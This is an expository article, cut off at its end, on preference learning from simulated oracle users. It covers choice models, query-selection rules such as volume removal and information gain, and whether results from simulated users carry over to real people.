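# Learning preferences from simulated oracle users, and whether the results hold for real people

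## Oracle users and how a learner asks about preferences

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their answers to questions. It exists because goals are hard to write down. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, recall a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and learned to turn in circles. People can demonstrate the behaviour instead, but most cannot steer a robot arm with many joints, and those who can drive do not always want a car to copy them. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cite their earlier finding that people expect to like an autonomous car that drives as they do, but in fact want a more defensive one. Choosing between two examples is easier than writing down a goal or demonstrating the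 behaviour.

Much of the research on learning preferences involves no people. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that many recent advances have been tested only on synthetic feedback. The person is replaced by a simulated user, a program that computes its answers from a goal the experimenter has written down. An oracle user is a simulated user that always gives the answer the goal favours. A method can come to depend on these perfect answers without anyone noticing, so it matters whether what it learns from an oracle carries over to real people, who may be unsure, make mistakes or change their minds.

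### The learning loop

Take a car that has to learn how one passenger likes to be driven. Basu, Singhal and Dragan built their experiments on this problem. They described driving by seven features: closeness to the lane centre, position relative to the road edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane, and avoidance of reversing. A trajectory is the sequence of positions and controls over one stretch of road. Adding up each feature along the trajectory gives a list of numbers, φ. The passenger's taste is a list of weights, w, with one weight per feature, and the reward is the weighted sum:

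R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Learning the taste then means learning w. (This is already a strong assumption. A passenger who likes speed up to a point and hates it beyond that point has no w in this scheme, unless someone adds a feature for it.)

An example with two features, speed and clearance from other cars, shows how the learning works. Suppose trajectory A overtakes a slow van and scores 6 for speed and 1 for clearance, while trajectory B stays behind the van and scores 1 for speed and 6 for clearance. A hurried passenger with weights (0.8, 0.6) values A at 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.4 and B at 4.4. A cautious passenger with weights (0.6, 0.8) values A at 4.4 and B at 5.4. The learner starts with no information about which passenger is in the car, so it gives each a probability of 50%.

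It shows A and B, gets an answer, and revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer | w, question)

A candidate w gains probability if it made the answer likely and loses probability if it did not. The car then picks another question and repeats the process. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied this loop to simulated driving, with the system composing its own questions. Common rules for picking the question are volume removal, which maximises the probability mass an answer is expected to remove from the candidates, and information gain, which maximises the expected fall in uncertainty. Real systems have far more than two candidates. Palan and colleagues, for instance, describe a starting belief spread evenly over every weight vector of length 1 or less.

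The update needs a value for P(answer | w, question), and this is where an assumption about people enters. The usual choice model is

P(A) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B))

where β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the better option wins. Dividing through by the numerator leaves only β(R_A − R_B), the gap in reward multiplied by β. It follows that doubling every weight has exactly the same effect as doubling β, and a value of β means little until someone has fixed the scale of w.

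For the hurried passenger, the gap between overtaking and staying behind is 1. The table shows the chance of picking the better option for that pair, for a near-tie, and for an easy choice.

| β | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 (the van) | Gap of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% |
| ∞ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the passenger picks A. A car that assumes β = 1 raises its belief in "hurried" from 50% to 73%, and a second answer of the same kind raises it to 88%. A car that assumes β = 0 treats the answers as coin flips, so its belief never changes. A car that assumes β = ∞ is certain after one answer. The probability of the cautious candidate drops to zero, and because the rule only multiplies, no later answer can raise it again. One answer is therefore enough if the passenger meant A, but the car can't correct its belief if the passenger pressed the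 wrong button.

### What makes a user an oracle

Basu, Singhal and Dragan define an oracle user in this setting as a simulated user with β = ∞. They distinguish the β that generates the simulated answers from the β in the learner's choice model. Both are infinite in their oracle experiment, so the user answers without error and the learner's model of the user is correct. With real people, either condition can fail. Even a learner that allows for noise can assume the wrong amount or the wrong kind, which is called misspecification.

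Deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, usually has no short list of named features. Its oracle instead uses the reward that designers have already engineered for a benchmark task. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, describes the ideal teacher of earlier work as one that adds up the engineered reward over each of two short clips and always prefers the clip with the higher total.

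An oracle that compares clips by total reward may get people's preferences wrong even when its answers contain no noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) draws on work by Knox and colleagues from 2022, who found that regret, roughly how far behaviour falls short of the best available, predicts human choices better than the total reward in a clip does. For example, a clip of a car weaving about on an empty road may well have a higher total than a clip of a car handling a traffic jam flawlessly, but many people would still prefer the driving in the traffic jam.

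### Measuring convergence

To find out whether the learned weights are approaching the true ones, experimenters usually compute a cosine. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, draw 100 weight vectors from the learner's current belief, take the cosine of the angle between each one and the true vector, and average:

m = (1/M) Σ (w_true · w_i) / (|w_true| |w_i|), with M = 100

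A value of 1 means every sample points in exactly the true direction. The length of the vectors doesn't affect the value, which is sensible because length and β are interchangeable.

Papers differ in whether they average before or after taking the cosine. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) averages the belief into a single vector, then takes that vector's cosine with the true one. Suppose the passenger cares equally about speed and clearance, and the car's belief is split evenly between "only speed matters" and "only clearance matters". The averaged vector points in the true direction and scores 1, even though both possibilities are wrong. Averaging the separate cosines gives 0.71.

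Neither version measures behaviour directly. The cosine between the hurried and the cautious passengers' weights above is 0.96, which would look like near-complete convergence on a plot, but the two passengers disagree about overtaking the van. Conversely, *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) starts from the observation that many different weights can produce indistinguishable behaviour, so questions that separate those weights gain little.

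The larger limitation is that the formula contains w_true. In a simulation, the experimenter knows w_true because they generated it at random before the first question, but no such vector is available for a real passenger. Basu, Singhal and Dragan used four measures in simulation: the probability of the true weights, the probability of weights close to them, the dot product with them, and the reward lost by acting on the learned weights. All four need the true weights, so the researchers had to drop them for real participants, whose true reward was, in their words, "internal to them". Instead, they showed each participant trajectories optimised for two learned rewards and asked which was better. This comparison can rank two learning methods, but it doesn't measure how far the better one still is from what the participant wants.

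*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) offers a partial solution. Alongside the cosine, it scores a learned reward by the probability that the reward assigns to a set of held-out answers. This score requires only answers, so it would also work for people. However, it treats a person's mistakes as correct answers, so a high score shows that the reward predicts what the person will answer, which matches what the person wants only if the answers are sound.

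### Why researchers simulate anyway

Lee and colleagues point out that testing candidate algorithms on real people is prohibitively slow, whereas a simulated teacher answers immediately and lets the experimenter measure the trained system's true return. Simulation allows far more runs, even in small studies. Basu, Singhal and Dragan tested two kinds of question on noisy simulated users, using 20 sets of true weights with 100 random seeds each, for a total of 4,000 runs of up to 40 questions. Their study with people had ten participants, who answered 40 questions each. Palan and colleagues report that a participant needed about 30 minutes to train a robot arm on a reaching task. At that pace, 4,000 runs would take 2,000 hours of people's time.

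Repeatability matters as much as cost. An experimenter can reset a simulated user to exactly the same state before testing a second learning method. A person who has already answered 20 questions has learned something about the task and may be bored with it. Kaufmann and colleagues accept these advantages and want synthetic feedback to remain a core part of evaluation, but they object to relying on it alone.

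Researchers still use simulated teachers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* simulates its labels to avoid collecting them from people, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the imperfect teachers of B-Pref for its robustness tests. Work on language models uses a less artificial simulator. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), it is a large reward model trained on real human feedback, which picks its answers at random according to the choice model above. Some papers now use both simulated and human teachers. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trained systems averaged 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with human ones over seven datasets, although on one walking task the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. The small average gap is encouraging,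 but the tasks were ones like "open the door", where everybody can see what counts as success, which is not the case for driving style.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, synthetic feedback leaves out human factors such as fatigue, distraction, delay and misunderstanding, as well as the fact that one person may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A lower β does not capture all of these. Fatigue might lower β gradually over a session, but the standard model holds β constant. The choice model does not include delay, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention an experiment in which one labeller's departure from the usual schedule disrupted training. A passenger who misunderstands the question, and thinks it is about which trajectory looks safer, can answer with perfect consistency, and the car will then converge quickly and with high confidence on a reward that does not match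 the passenger's preferences.

### Four departures from the oracle

Real people's answers differ from an oracle's in at least four ways, which are worth distinguishing because their remedies have little in common.

A passenger may slip and press B when they want A. They have a preference and could report it correctly, so asking more questions will usually correct for the slip. But slips differ from the noise in the choice model. With β = 1 and a gap of 5, the model gives a wrong answer a probability below 1%, while a passenger who presses the wrong button on one question in ten does so on easy questions too. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) makes this distinction between its two imperfect teachers, and notes that the teacher whose answers are randomly flipped produces labels that no reward function can explain.

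A passenger may also be unable to tell the options apart. Repeating the question would not help, but asking about a pair that is easier to tell apart can. *PB$^2$* (2025) simulates this with a teacher that answers at random whenever the two returns are within a set fraction of each other, and treats this teacher as more realistic than one that can detect any difference.

Some passengers' preferences change along the way. Each answer may be correct when given, but the answers reflect different rewards, and pooling them can produce a reward that never fits the passenger. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) give the example of someone who politely brakes for a car that cuts in, gets annoyed, and next time prefers to close the gap. They model such a person with several reward functions and a rule for switching between them, which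 they call reward dynamics.

The last case is a passenger with no settled preference. Someone who has never thought about following distance will still pick a clip when asked, perhaps because of whatever stood out in it. There is then no w_true for the answer to match or for the learner's estimate to converge to. Basu, Singhal and Dragan come close to describing this case when they remark that people might not know what they want until they see it, which could mean that seeing the options reveals a preference or creates one.

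All four can produce the same pattern in the data. If a passenger is shown the van twice and chooses A the first time and B the second, a learner with a single w and a single β can only explain the change as noise.

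## Choosing which question to ask when users cannot tell the options apart

A passenger who cannot tell two trajectories apart answers more or less at random. The car picks the trajectories, so it has some control over how often this happens. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate. At the start, every speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely to be the one its owner wants. To halve that range with one question, the robot should ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. An oracle user would answer correctly, but a person can't see the difference and has to guess.

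### Three rules for picking a question

Volume removal treats the learner's belief as a quantity of probability that adds up to 1. When an answer a arrives, the update multiplies each candidate w by P(a | w, question). Before the learner rescales the result, the amount left over is the average of those probabilities over the belief, P(a), so the answer has removed 1 − P(a). The learner expects answer a with probability P(a), which makes the expected removal

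Σ P(a)(1 − P(a)) = 1 − Σ P(a)²

With two possible answers, this is largest when each looks 50% likely, and the maximum is 0.5.

The trouble is that an answer can look 50% likely for two very different reasons. Half the candidates may firmly predict A and the other half firmly predict B, in which case the answer will settle a lot. Or every single candidate may predict a coin flip. Two identical trajectories are the extreme case: each w gives A and B a probability of 50%, so the expected removal is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the highest possible score. But the answer multiplies every candidate by the same 0.5, and after rescaling the belief is exactly what it was before. Bıyık and colleagues prove the general version, in which K identical options reach the maximum of 1 − 1/K. (Their printed proof squares each candidate's probabilities before averaging, whereas the formula they compute with squares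 the average. Identical options reach the maximum either way.)

Volume removal had worked well in earlier studies despite this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues argue that it worked because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a local maximum, which may be a more informative question than the global maximum.

Information gain separates the two kinds of 50%. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures unpredictability in bits: a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The rule picks the question that maximises

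H(answer | question) − average over w of H(answer | w, question)

The entropy on the left measures how unpredictable the answer is to the learner. The average on the right measures how unpredictable the answer would still be if w were known, and this remainder is the person's own uncertainty. For identical trajectories, both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is 0. Computing the gain takes about as much work as computing volume removal, since both rules use the same sampled weight vectors.

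Deep reinforcement learning usually has no explicit belief over weights, so researchers use disagreement within an ensemble instead. They train several reward networks on the same answers from different random starting points, and ask about the pair for which the networks' predictions vary most:

variance = (1/K) Σ (P_k(A) − P̄(A))²

where P_k(A) is network k's predicted chance of A, P̄(A) is the mean over the networks, and K is now the number of networks. A common version, described by Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses three networks. Identical clips score 0 here too, because every network predicts 50%. Three networks are a crude substitute for a belief, though, and they can all agree on something false.

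The table compares the rules using the hurried and cautious passengers. The car gives each passenger a probability of 50% and treats them as a two-member ensemble. In every row but the bottom one, the hurried passenger prefers A by the stated gap and the cautious passenger prefers B by the same gap. The car assumes β = 1 in every column but the last.

| Pair | Chance of A (hurried / cautious) | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Variance | Information gain if β = ∞ |
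| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap of 0.1 | 52.5% / 47.5% | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| Gap of 1 (the van) | 73% / 27% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Gap of 5 | 99.3% / 0.7% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Both prefer A by 5 | 99.3% / 99.3% | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the top four rows the same score. For two answers, that score, 1 − ΣP(a)², equals twice the variance of P(A | w) across candidates plus twice the average of P(A | w)(1 − P(A | w)). The variance measures disagreement between candidates, which the learner can resolve by asking. The average measures the noise that each candidate predicts in the person's answer, and volume removal counts this noise as if it were as useful as the disagreement.

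### Why an oracle experiment cannot separate the rules

The last column of the table is the oracle's. If the learner assumes β = ∞ and the user always has a strict preference, each candidate predicts the answer with certainty. The person's own uncertainty is then zero, and information gain reduces to the entropy of the predicted answer. Writing p for the learner's predicted chance of A, the two scores are:

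- volume removal: 2p(1 − p)
- information gain: −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Both are 0 when p is 0 or 1, and both rise steadily towards p = ½. Any question that scores higher on one therefore scores higher on the other, and two learners using these rules would ask the same questions, apart from ties. (This holds only for two answers. With three, predicted chances of 50%, 50% and 0% beat 70%, 15% and 15% on volume removal and lose to them on information gain.)

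An experiment with oracle users and a learner that assumes error-free answers can't show which rule suits people, because the rules would tie. Letting the learner assume some noise while the user stays an oracle doesn't fix this. The rules would then pick different questions, but the simulated user would still answer the hard ones correctly, so the results would miss the main drawback of asking them, which is that people may answer wrongly.

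### Near-ties and the person's ability to answer

Near-ties become harder to avoid as learning progresses. Suppose the car has narrowed its belief to a few weight vectors that point in almost the same direction. These vectors agree about most pairs of trajectories and disagree only when the difference in features, Δφ, is nearly at right angles to all of them. The reward gap, w·Δφ, is then close to zero unless Δφ is very large. An oracle answers even these questions correctly, so the learner can keep halving the set of remaining candidates. But a person with β = 1 answers near-ties almost at random, and in the table the van question yields about 90 times as much information as the question with a reward gap of 0.1.

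Information gain gets around this by picking trajectories that differ more. The gap of 5 in the table needs something like a trajectory that scores 26 for speed and 1 for clearance against one that scores 1 and 26. The two passengers' weights are still similar, but the larger differences between the trajectories magnify the small difference in weights. This works only as far as the car and the road allow such extremes. It also relies on the choice model, which assumes that only a large gap in reward makes a question easy. A passenger who has never weighed speed against clearance may find the 26-against-1 question quite hard, even though the model treats it as easy. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

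### Simulated users and the "About Equal" option

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem (a linear dynamical system), a driving task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. For each task they drew 100 true weight vectors at random and chose questions from 500,000 randomly generated pairs. The simulated users were noisy. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes when answering those questions.

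Half of the runs added an "About Equal" answer, an idea that Basu, Singhal and Dragan had already tried in 2018. The choice model then needs a threshold δ, the smallest difference the person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R_B − R_A))

P("About Equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

Setting δ to 0 gives back the ordinary choice model. With δ = 1, the value used in the study, the hurried passenger answers the van question with A 50% of the time, "About Equal" 38% and B 12%. Without the option, the chance of the wrong answer was 27%. The average number of wrong answers per simulated run fell in the same way:

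| Rule and answers allowed | Control problem | Driving | Tossing | Reaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume removal, A or B | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Information gain, A or B | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Volume removal, with "About Equal" | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Information gain, with "About Equal" | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The "About Equal" option also helps volume removal because identical trajectories no longer reach the maximum score. They still come close, scoring 0.64 with δ = 1 against a maximum of 0.67 for three equally likely answers, so it isn't surprising that information gain stayed ahead. Users also chose "About Equal" less often under information gain, between 6.3 and 9.1 times per run compared with 10.7 to 11.4 under volume removal.

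The "About Equal" option reduces mistakes, and the answers themselves also help the learner. When the researchers discarded these answers instead of learning from them, learning slowed on three of the four tasks. This makes sense, since a person who finds overtaking and staying behind about equal reveals something about how they trade speed against clearance. The option also beat forced choices when each simulated user had a different threshold, between 0 and 2, that the learner didn't know.

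These simulations are limited evidence about people for two reasons. First, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than picking pairs at random. Random pairs are seldom near-ties, so much of the difficulty in the volume removal runs came from how volume removal chooses questions, and a learner could have avoided it by choosing at random. Second, the simulated users answered according to the same kind of choice model that information gain uses to predict how hard a question will be, so its estimate of the user's uncertainty was correct by construction.

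### What participants reported

The user study tested that estimate on real people, whose answers need not follow the model. Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 participants for the simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by each rule, in shuffled order so that nobody knew which rule had produced a given question. After each question, participants rated the ease of the choice on a seven-point scale and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

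Participants found the information gain questions easier than the volume removal questions on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal gave them several pairs that they could not distinguish, as expected from the theorem about identical options. Information gain gave them significantly fewer of these pairs in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of those two tasks, participants compared two trajectories, each optimised for the reward learned from one set of questions, and on average preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

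This is good evidence that the ranking of the two rules carries over from noisy simulated users to people, at least on small tasks. It's weaker evidence about how closely people resemble the choice model. Participants first ranked the features, described in plain language, with the stated purpose of encouraging consistency. That probably made them more like simulated users than an ordinary passenger would be. The study also forced a choice between A and B, so the evidence here for the benefit of "About Equal" comes only from simulation. A group that got randomly chosen questions would have been a useful comparison, because random questions came close to information gain on wrong answers in simulation.

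In an additional study in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021), 15 people trained the Fetch robot with one demonstration and 15 questions chosen by volume removal. They preferred the result to that of a system that learned from five demonstrations alone, but they did not rate the training as easier (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait of about 45 seconds while the system computed each question, and one found it hard to work out the purpose of the questions. Simulated users never have to wait for a question, so a comparison that counts only the number of answers leaves out this delay.

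### When to stop asking

Questions also take up the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty c from each question's information gain and stop as soon as the best remaining question has a negative score. Their proof that stopping is right at that point uses diminishing returns. A series of future questions can't yield more information in total than the sum of what each would yield if asked now, and none of them would now yield enough to offset its penalty.

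That argument covers lists of questions fixed in advance. A learner that decides after each answer whether to continue can do better. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the passenger is hurried, can ask only about the van, and each question carries a penalty of 0.06 bits. The question yields 0.059 bits on average, so the rule is to stop. But an unexpected B, which has a probability of 32%, would lower the car's confidence to 77% and raise the value of asking again to 0.115 bits. A car that asks once, and asks again only after a B, gains about 0.017 bits on average after penalties, compared with asking nothing. The underlying problem also appears in the 2021 article, which drops the 2019 paper's guarantee about picking questions one at a time. The guarantee requires that a question's expected value never rise after earlier answers, whatever they were, and information gain doesn't meet that requirement.

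Setting c is the harder problem in using the rule with people. The researchers ran 100 simulated users, found the value of c that would have stopped each run just as the learned weights settled, and averaged these values. On 100 new simulated users, the rule then stopped close to the best time. But they judged whether the weights had settled by the cosine between the learned and true weights, so c can't be set this way for a real person, whose true weights are unknown. The user study did not test the rule, since every participant answered a fixed number of questions. A designer would have to take c from simulation without knowing whether it matches a real passenger's patience.

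### Near-ties in market research

Market researchers have asked buyers to compare nearly tied options since the late 1970s. In conjoint analysis, they use a buyer's judgements of whole products to estimate how much each feature is worth to that buyer. Adaptive conjoint analysis, a widely used commercial version, picks each new pair of products to be as close as possible in estimated value, which is called utility balance. The buyer then rates how strongly they prefer one of the two.

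Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, showed that choosing questions that look close to a tie distorts the estimates even when respondents' errors average out to zero. Their simplest case has two features, such as a handle and a logo on a laptop bag, where the handle is worth more. The first question compares a bag that has only the handle with a bag that has only the logo, and the answer is the true difference in value plus an error. The researcher then asks directly about whichever feature now seems to be worth less, because that comparison looks closer to a tie. Usually this is the logo, and the researcher estimates the handle's value by adding the first answer to the logo's value. If the first error is negative enough to reverse the order, the researcher asks about the handle instead, so the most negative errors never enter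 the estimate of the handle's value and those that do are positive on average. When the order does reverse, the same selection inflates the logo's value.

Which question comes next depends on the errors in earlier answers, a problem statisticians call endogeneity. Hauser and Toubia compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. Similarly, the pair that looks most balanced tends to be one whose difference the researcher has underestimated. An oracle makes no errors, so the bias disappears in the two-feature case.

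In their simulation of 1,000 respondents with ten features, the estimates came out 18% too high for the least valuable feature and about 11% to 12% too high for the most valuable ones. Since the inflation is uneven, it doesn't cancel when researchers convert the estimates into money. Buyers would pay $150 for one feature, but the estimate was $142, so a company would have dropped the feature if it cost $145 to make. The bias vanished when the researchers kept the balanced questions but redrew the errors so that they no longer influenced the choice of question.

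Another comparison used real respondents' answers about laptop bags, from data Toubia and colleagues published in 2003. In it, 88 people answered a fixed set of questions and 80 others answered adaptive ones. The estimated values averaged 42% higher in the adaptive group, and the apparent willingness to pay for a handle was about $28, compared with about $16 in the fixed group. The groups were made up of different people whose true values were unknown, and Hauser and Toubia call the result only suggestive. They also found that, in one set of real data, balanced questions led to response errors at least as large as fixed questions did.

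How much of this applies to the robot learners is disputed. A reply, *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argues that the way a researcher picked the questions doesn't matter for estimation if the analysis takes all its evidence from the likelihood function, as Bayesian analysis does. The car in the running example learns by Bayes' rule, so by this argument it would avoid the bias. But the likelihood function here is the choice model, and the argument assumes that model is correct. If people don't answer as the model assumes, the rule for picking questions determines which of the model's errors affect the learner most often. A learner that keeps asking people to choose between nearly equal options depends heavily on how well the model describes those choices. Hauser and Toubia report that shrinkage estimates, which pull each person's values towards the group's, do not remove the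 bias.

### Questions about behaviour the learner no longer produces

A question can be informative about the reward without helping the system learn to act. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment, where the policy is the system's current way of behaving. They imagine a robot that is trying to grasp blocks while its overseer answers a question about whether the robot should avoid harming people. The answer improves the reward model but doesn't help the robot learn to pick up a block.

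Many systems store all their past behaviour and draw questions from the whole store, so the questions can be about movements the current policy would hardly ever make. Hu and colleagues found that both random selection and ensemble disagreement often chose such questions in a simple task, moving to a goal across a 10-by-10 square. Their remedy is to use a single reward network and pick pairs at random from recent behaviour only, which in most tasks means the ten latest trajectories. They also trained the policy more on recent experience and trained the reward network on many shorter cuts of each labelled clip. On six simulated walking and running tasks and three manipulation tasks, the combination did better than earlier disagreement-based methods with the same number of answers. Drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the full store made the results worse.

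The use of a scripted oracle matters more than usual in these benchmark experiments because many of the clips being compared will look alike. They come from the last ten trajectories, and so from almost the same policy. The oracle detects any difference in reward, however small, but a person may find two nearly identical attempts at walking as hard to tell apart as speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. The remedy could still work with people, because it saves questions that would otherwise be wasted, but the experiments don't measure how often people would fail to tell the clips apart, which is the problem it is most likely to cause.

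### Active selection against random questions

Hu and colleagues started from the observation in earlier work that carefully designed selection rules often beat random questions only marginally. Recent studies haven't settled how much such rules help. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) asked a simulated crowd to mark a system's actions as right or wrong, and requested feedback only on the actions whose quality was most uncertain. Their preliminary results, on three simple games and a simulator of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, show faster learning in most tasks. The feedback came from a pre-trained oracle rather than real people. The learner's model of the crowd allows for unreliable and even hostile trainers, but it assumes that each trainer is equally reliable on all questions. It therefore leaves out the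 added risk of a wrong answer on a close call, which Bıyık and colleagues found in volume removal.

Much of the current work concerns language models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten papers from 2023 to 2025 on actively choosing which pairs of responses to label. This work makes assumptions familiar from robotics. *ActiveDPO* (2025), for example, bases its theory on the assumptions that a true reward function exists and that people answer according to the standard choice model. It treats a pair as more uncertain the more its effect on the reward model's parameters differs from the effects of pairs already labelled. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this means choosing pairs whose features differ in new ways, whether or not the person can tell which response is better.

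*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly compared active selection with random selection. The experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of responses marked better and worse, without a separate reward model. The pairs came from the model as it was being trained. The active method picked the prompts to which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward, so it avoided near-ties. The experiments trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions.

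Active selection brought little or no improvement. With a strong reward model as the judge, one of the trained models beat its starting version in 50% to 60% of comparisons under both active and random selection, and the difference between the two was not significant. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection did worse than random. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model needs only slight steering, and that its own responses are informative enough for a random sample to cover what it has to learn. They tested only one active method, which was not one of the rules derived above, so choosing questions by information gain or ensemble disagreement could still help.

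Active selection did help in one case, when the small model Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness. Its accuracy on general benchmarks hardly changed with active selection, but with random pairs it fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. The benefit was much smaller for the two other models in that test.

All the answers came from reward models and GPT-5 models, not from people. Active selection took about 20 times as long per round as random selection, and when a program supplies the labels, computing time is most of the expense. With people supplying the labels, the extra computing might be worthwhile if it meant they had to answer fewer questions, but in these experiments active selection achieved no better win rates than random selection with the same number of labels.

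## Wrong and noisy answers

Suppose the hurried passenger wants the car to overtake the van but presses the button for staying behind. Until then, the car considered the hurried and the cautious passenger equally likely. The hurried passenger's reward favours overtaking by one unit, and the cautious passenger's favours staying behind by one unit. Dividing the probabilities that the choice model gives for this answer shows how far the slip shifts the odds:

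P(stay behind | cautious) / P(stay behind | hurried) = e^β

With β = 1.6, the odds are now about 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong passenger, and with β = 5.65 they are about 284 to 1. A learner that assumes the user is an oracle permanently rules out the hurried passenger.

As long as β is finite, the car can recover from a slip. One correct answer to the same question cancels it exactly, because it shifts the odds by the same factor in the other direction. The harm depends on which questions people get wrong as well as how many, because the exponent is β times the reward gap. A slip on an easier question, where the gap is larger, does more damage. With β = 1.6 and a gap of 5, one slip shifts the odds by a factor of about 3,000, and the passenger has to answer the van question correctly five times to make up for it.

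### From oracle users to ten drivers

Those two values of β come from real people. Basu and colleagues estimated them in their 2018 study, which tried one idea on oracle users, then on noisy users and finally on participants. The idea was to follow each comparison with a question about the reason for it: which feature was most responsible for the preference? The learner predicts the answer with a second choice model,

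P(feature f) ∝ exp(β_f · w_f · |Δφ_f|)

where Δφ_f is the difference between the two trajectories on feature f, and β_f is a separate rationality coefficient for this kind of question. Overtaking and staying behind differ by 5 on both speed and clearance. For the hurried passenger, speed therefore accounts for 0.8 × 5 = 4 units and clearance for 0.6 × 5 = 3. With β_f = 2.5, the value the learner assumed for noisy users, the hurried passenger names speed 92% of the time and the cautious passenger only 8%.

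The learner treats the button press and the stated reason as independent given w, so a correct reason still counts as evidence after a wrong press. If the hurried passenger presses the wrong button but names speed as the reason, the odds against the truth fall from 284:1 to about 23:1.

The oracle experiment used 20 sets of true weights and a pool of 7,000 questions built from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 road situations. Adding the feature question improved all four measures of learning. The clearest gain was in the probability the learner assigned to the true weights (F = 374, p < 0.0001). The gain in the direction of its single best guess was much less clear (F = 4.9, p = 0.02).

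To make the simulated users more realistic, the researchers ran a pilot with a few people. They first estimated each person's weights, then asked new questions, and then searched for the β that made the answers most likely:

β* = argmax Σ log [1 / (1 + exp(−β g_i))]

Here g_i is the reward gap in favour of the option the person chose on question i, so it is negative if they chose the worse option. The average β was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons that came with a feature question. For a gap of 1, these values imply a wrong answer on 17% of plain comparisons and 0.35% of those with a feature question.

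This method needs the person's true weights, but the researchers only had estimates. If those estimates are inaccurate, some correct answers will look like mistakes, and the person will seem noisier than they are.

The size of the difference surprised the researchers, who suggest that the two methods may have picked different kinds of question. The richer method chose pairs that differed little overall and on only a few features, which may be easier to compare. Most people in the pilot also felt that the feature questions helped them compare (the average rating was 6.0 out of 7). But if the researchers' explanation is right, it's a problem for the choice model, which treats questions as harder when the reward gap is smaller and has no term for the number of features in conflict. β then depends on both the person and the type of question, so a value measured on one type can't be assumed to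 hold for another.

The simulation with noisy users gave the richer questions a clear win on all four measures (p < 0.0001). This was partly built in, because the researchers followed the pilot and gave the simulated users different accuracy in the two conditions. (The caption of one plot has β = 5 for plain comparisons and 2 for richer ones, which reverses the pilot's order and may be a labelling mistake.)

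Next, they varied how accurately simulated users answered the feature question while the learner kept assuming β_f = 2.5. Performance ranged from about the level of plain comparisons, when users named features at random, to the oracle's level, when they made no errors. The assumed value was lower than the pilot's estimate of 3.8, but this cautious choice reduced performance only slightly. That's reassuring about the feature question, but the simulated users answered every comparison perfectly, so the experiment doesn't test a learner that assumes careful comparisons and gets careless ones, as in the opening example.

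Another simulation allowed users to say "I don't know" to the feature question. The simulated user did so whenever the choice model gave all seven features similar chances, between 8% and 21% each. For one set of true weights, averaged over 100 runs of 40 questions, the results were:

| Feature question | Probability of the true weights | Probability of weights close to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
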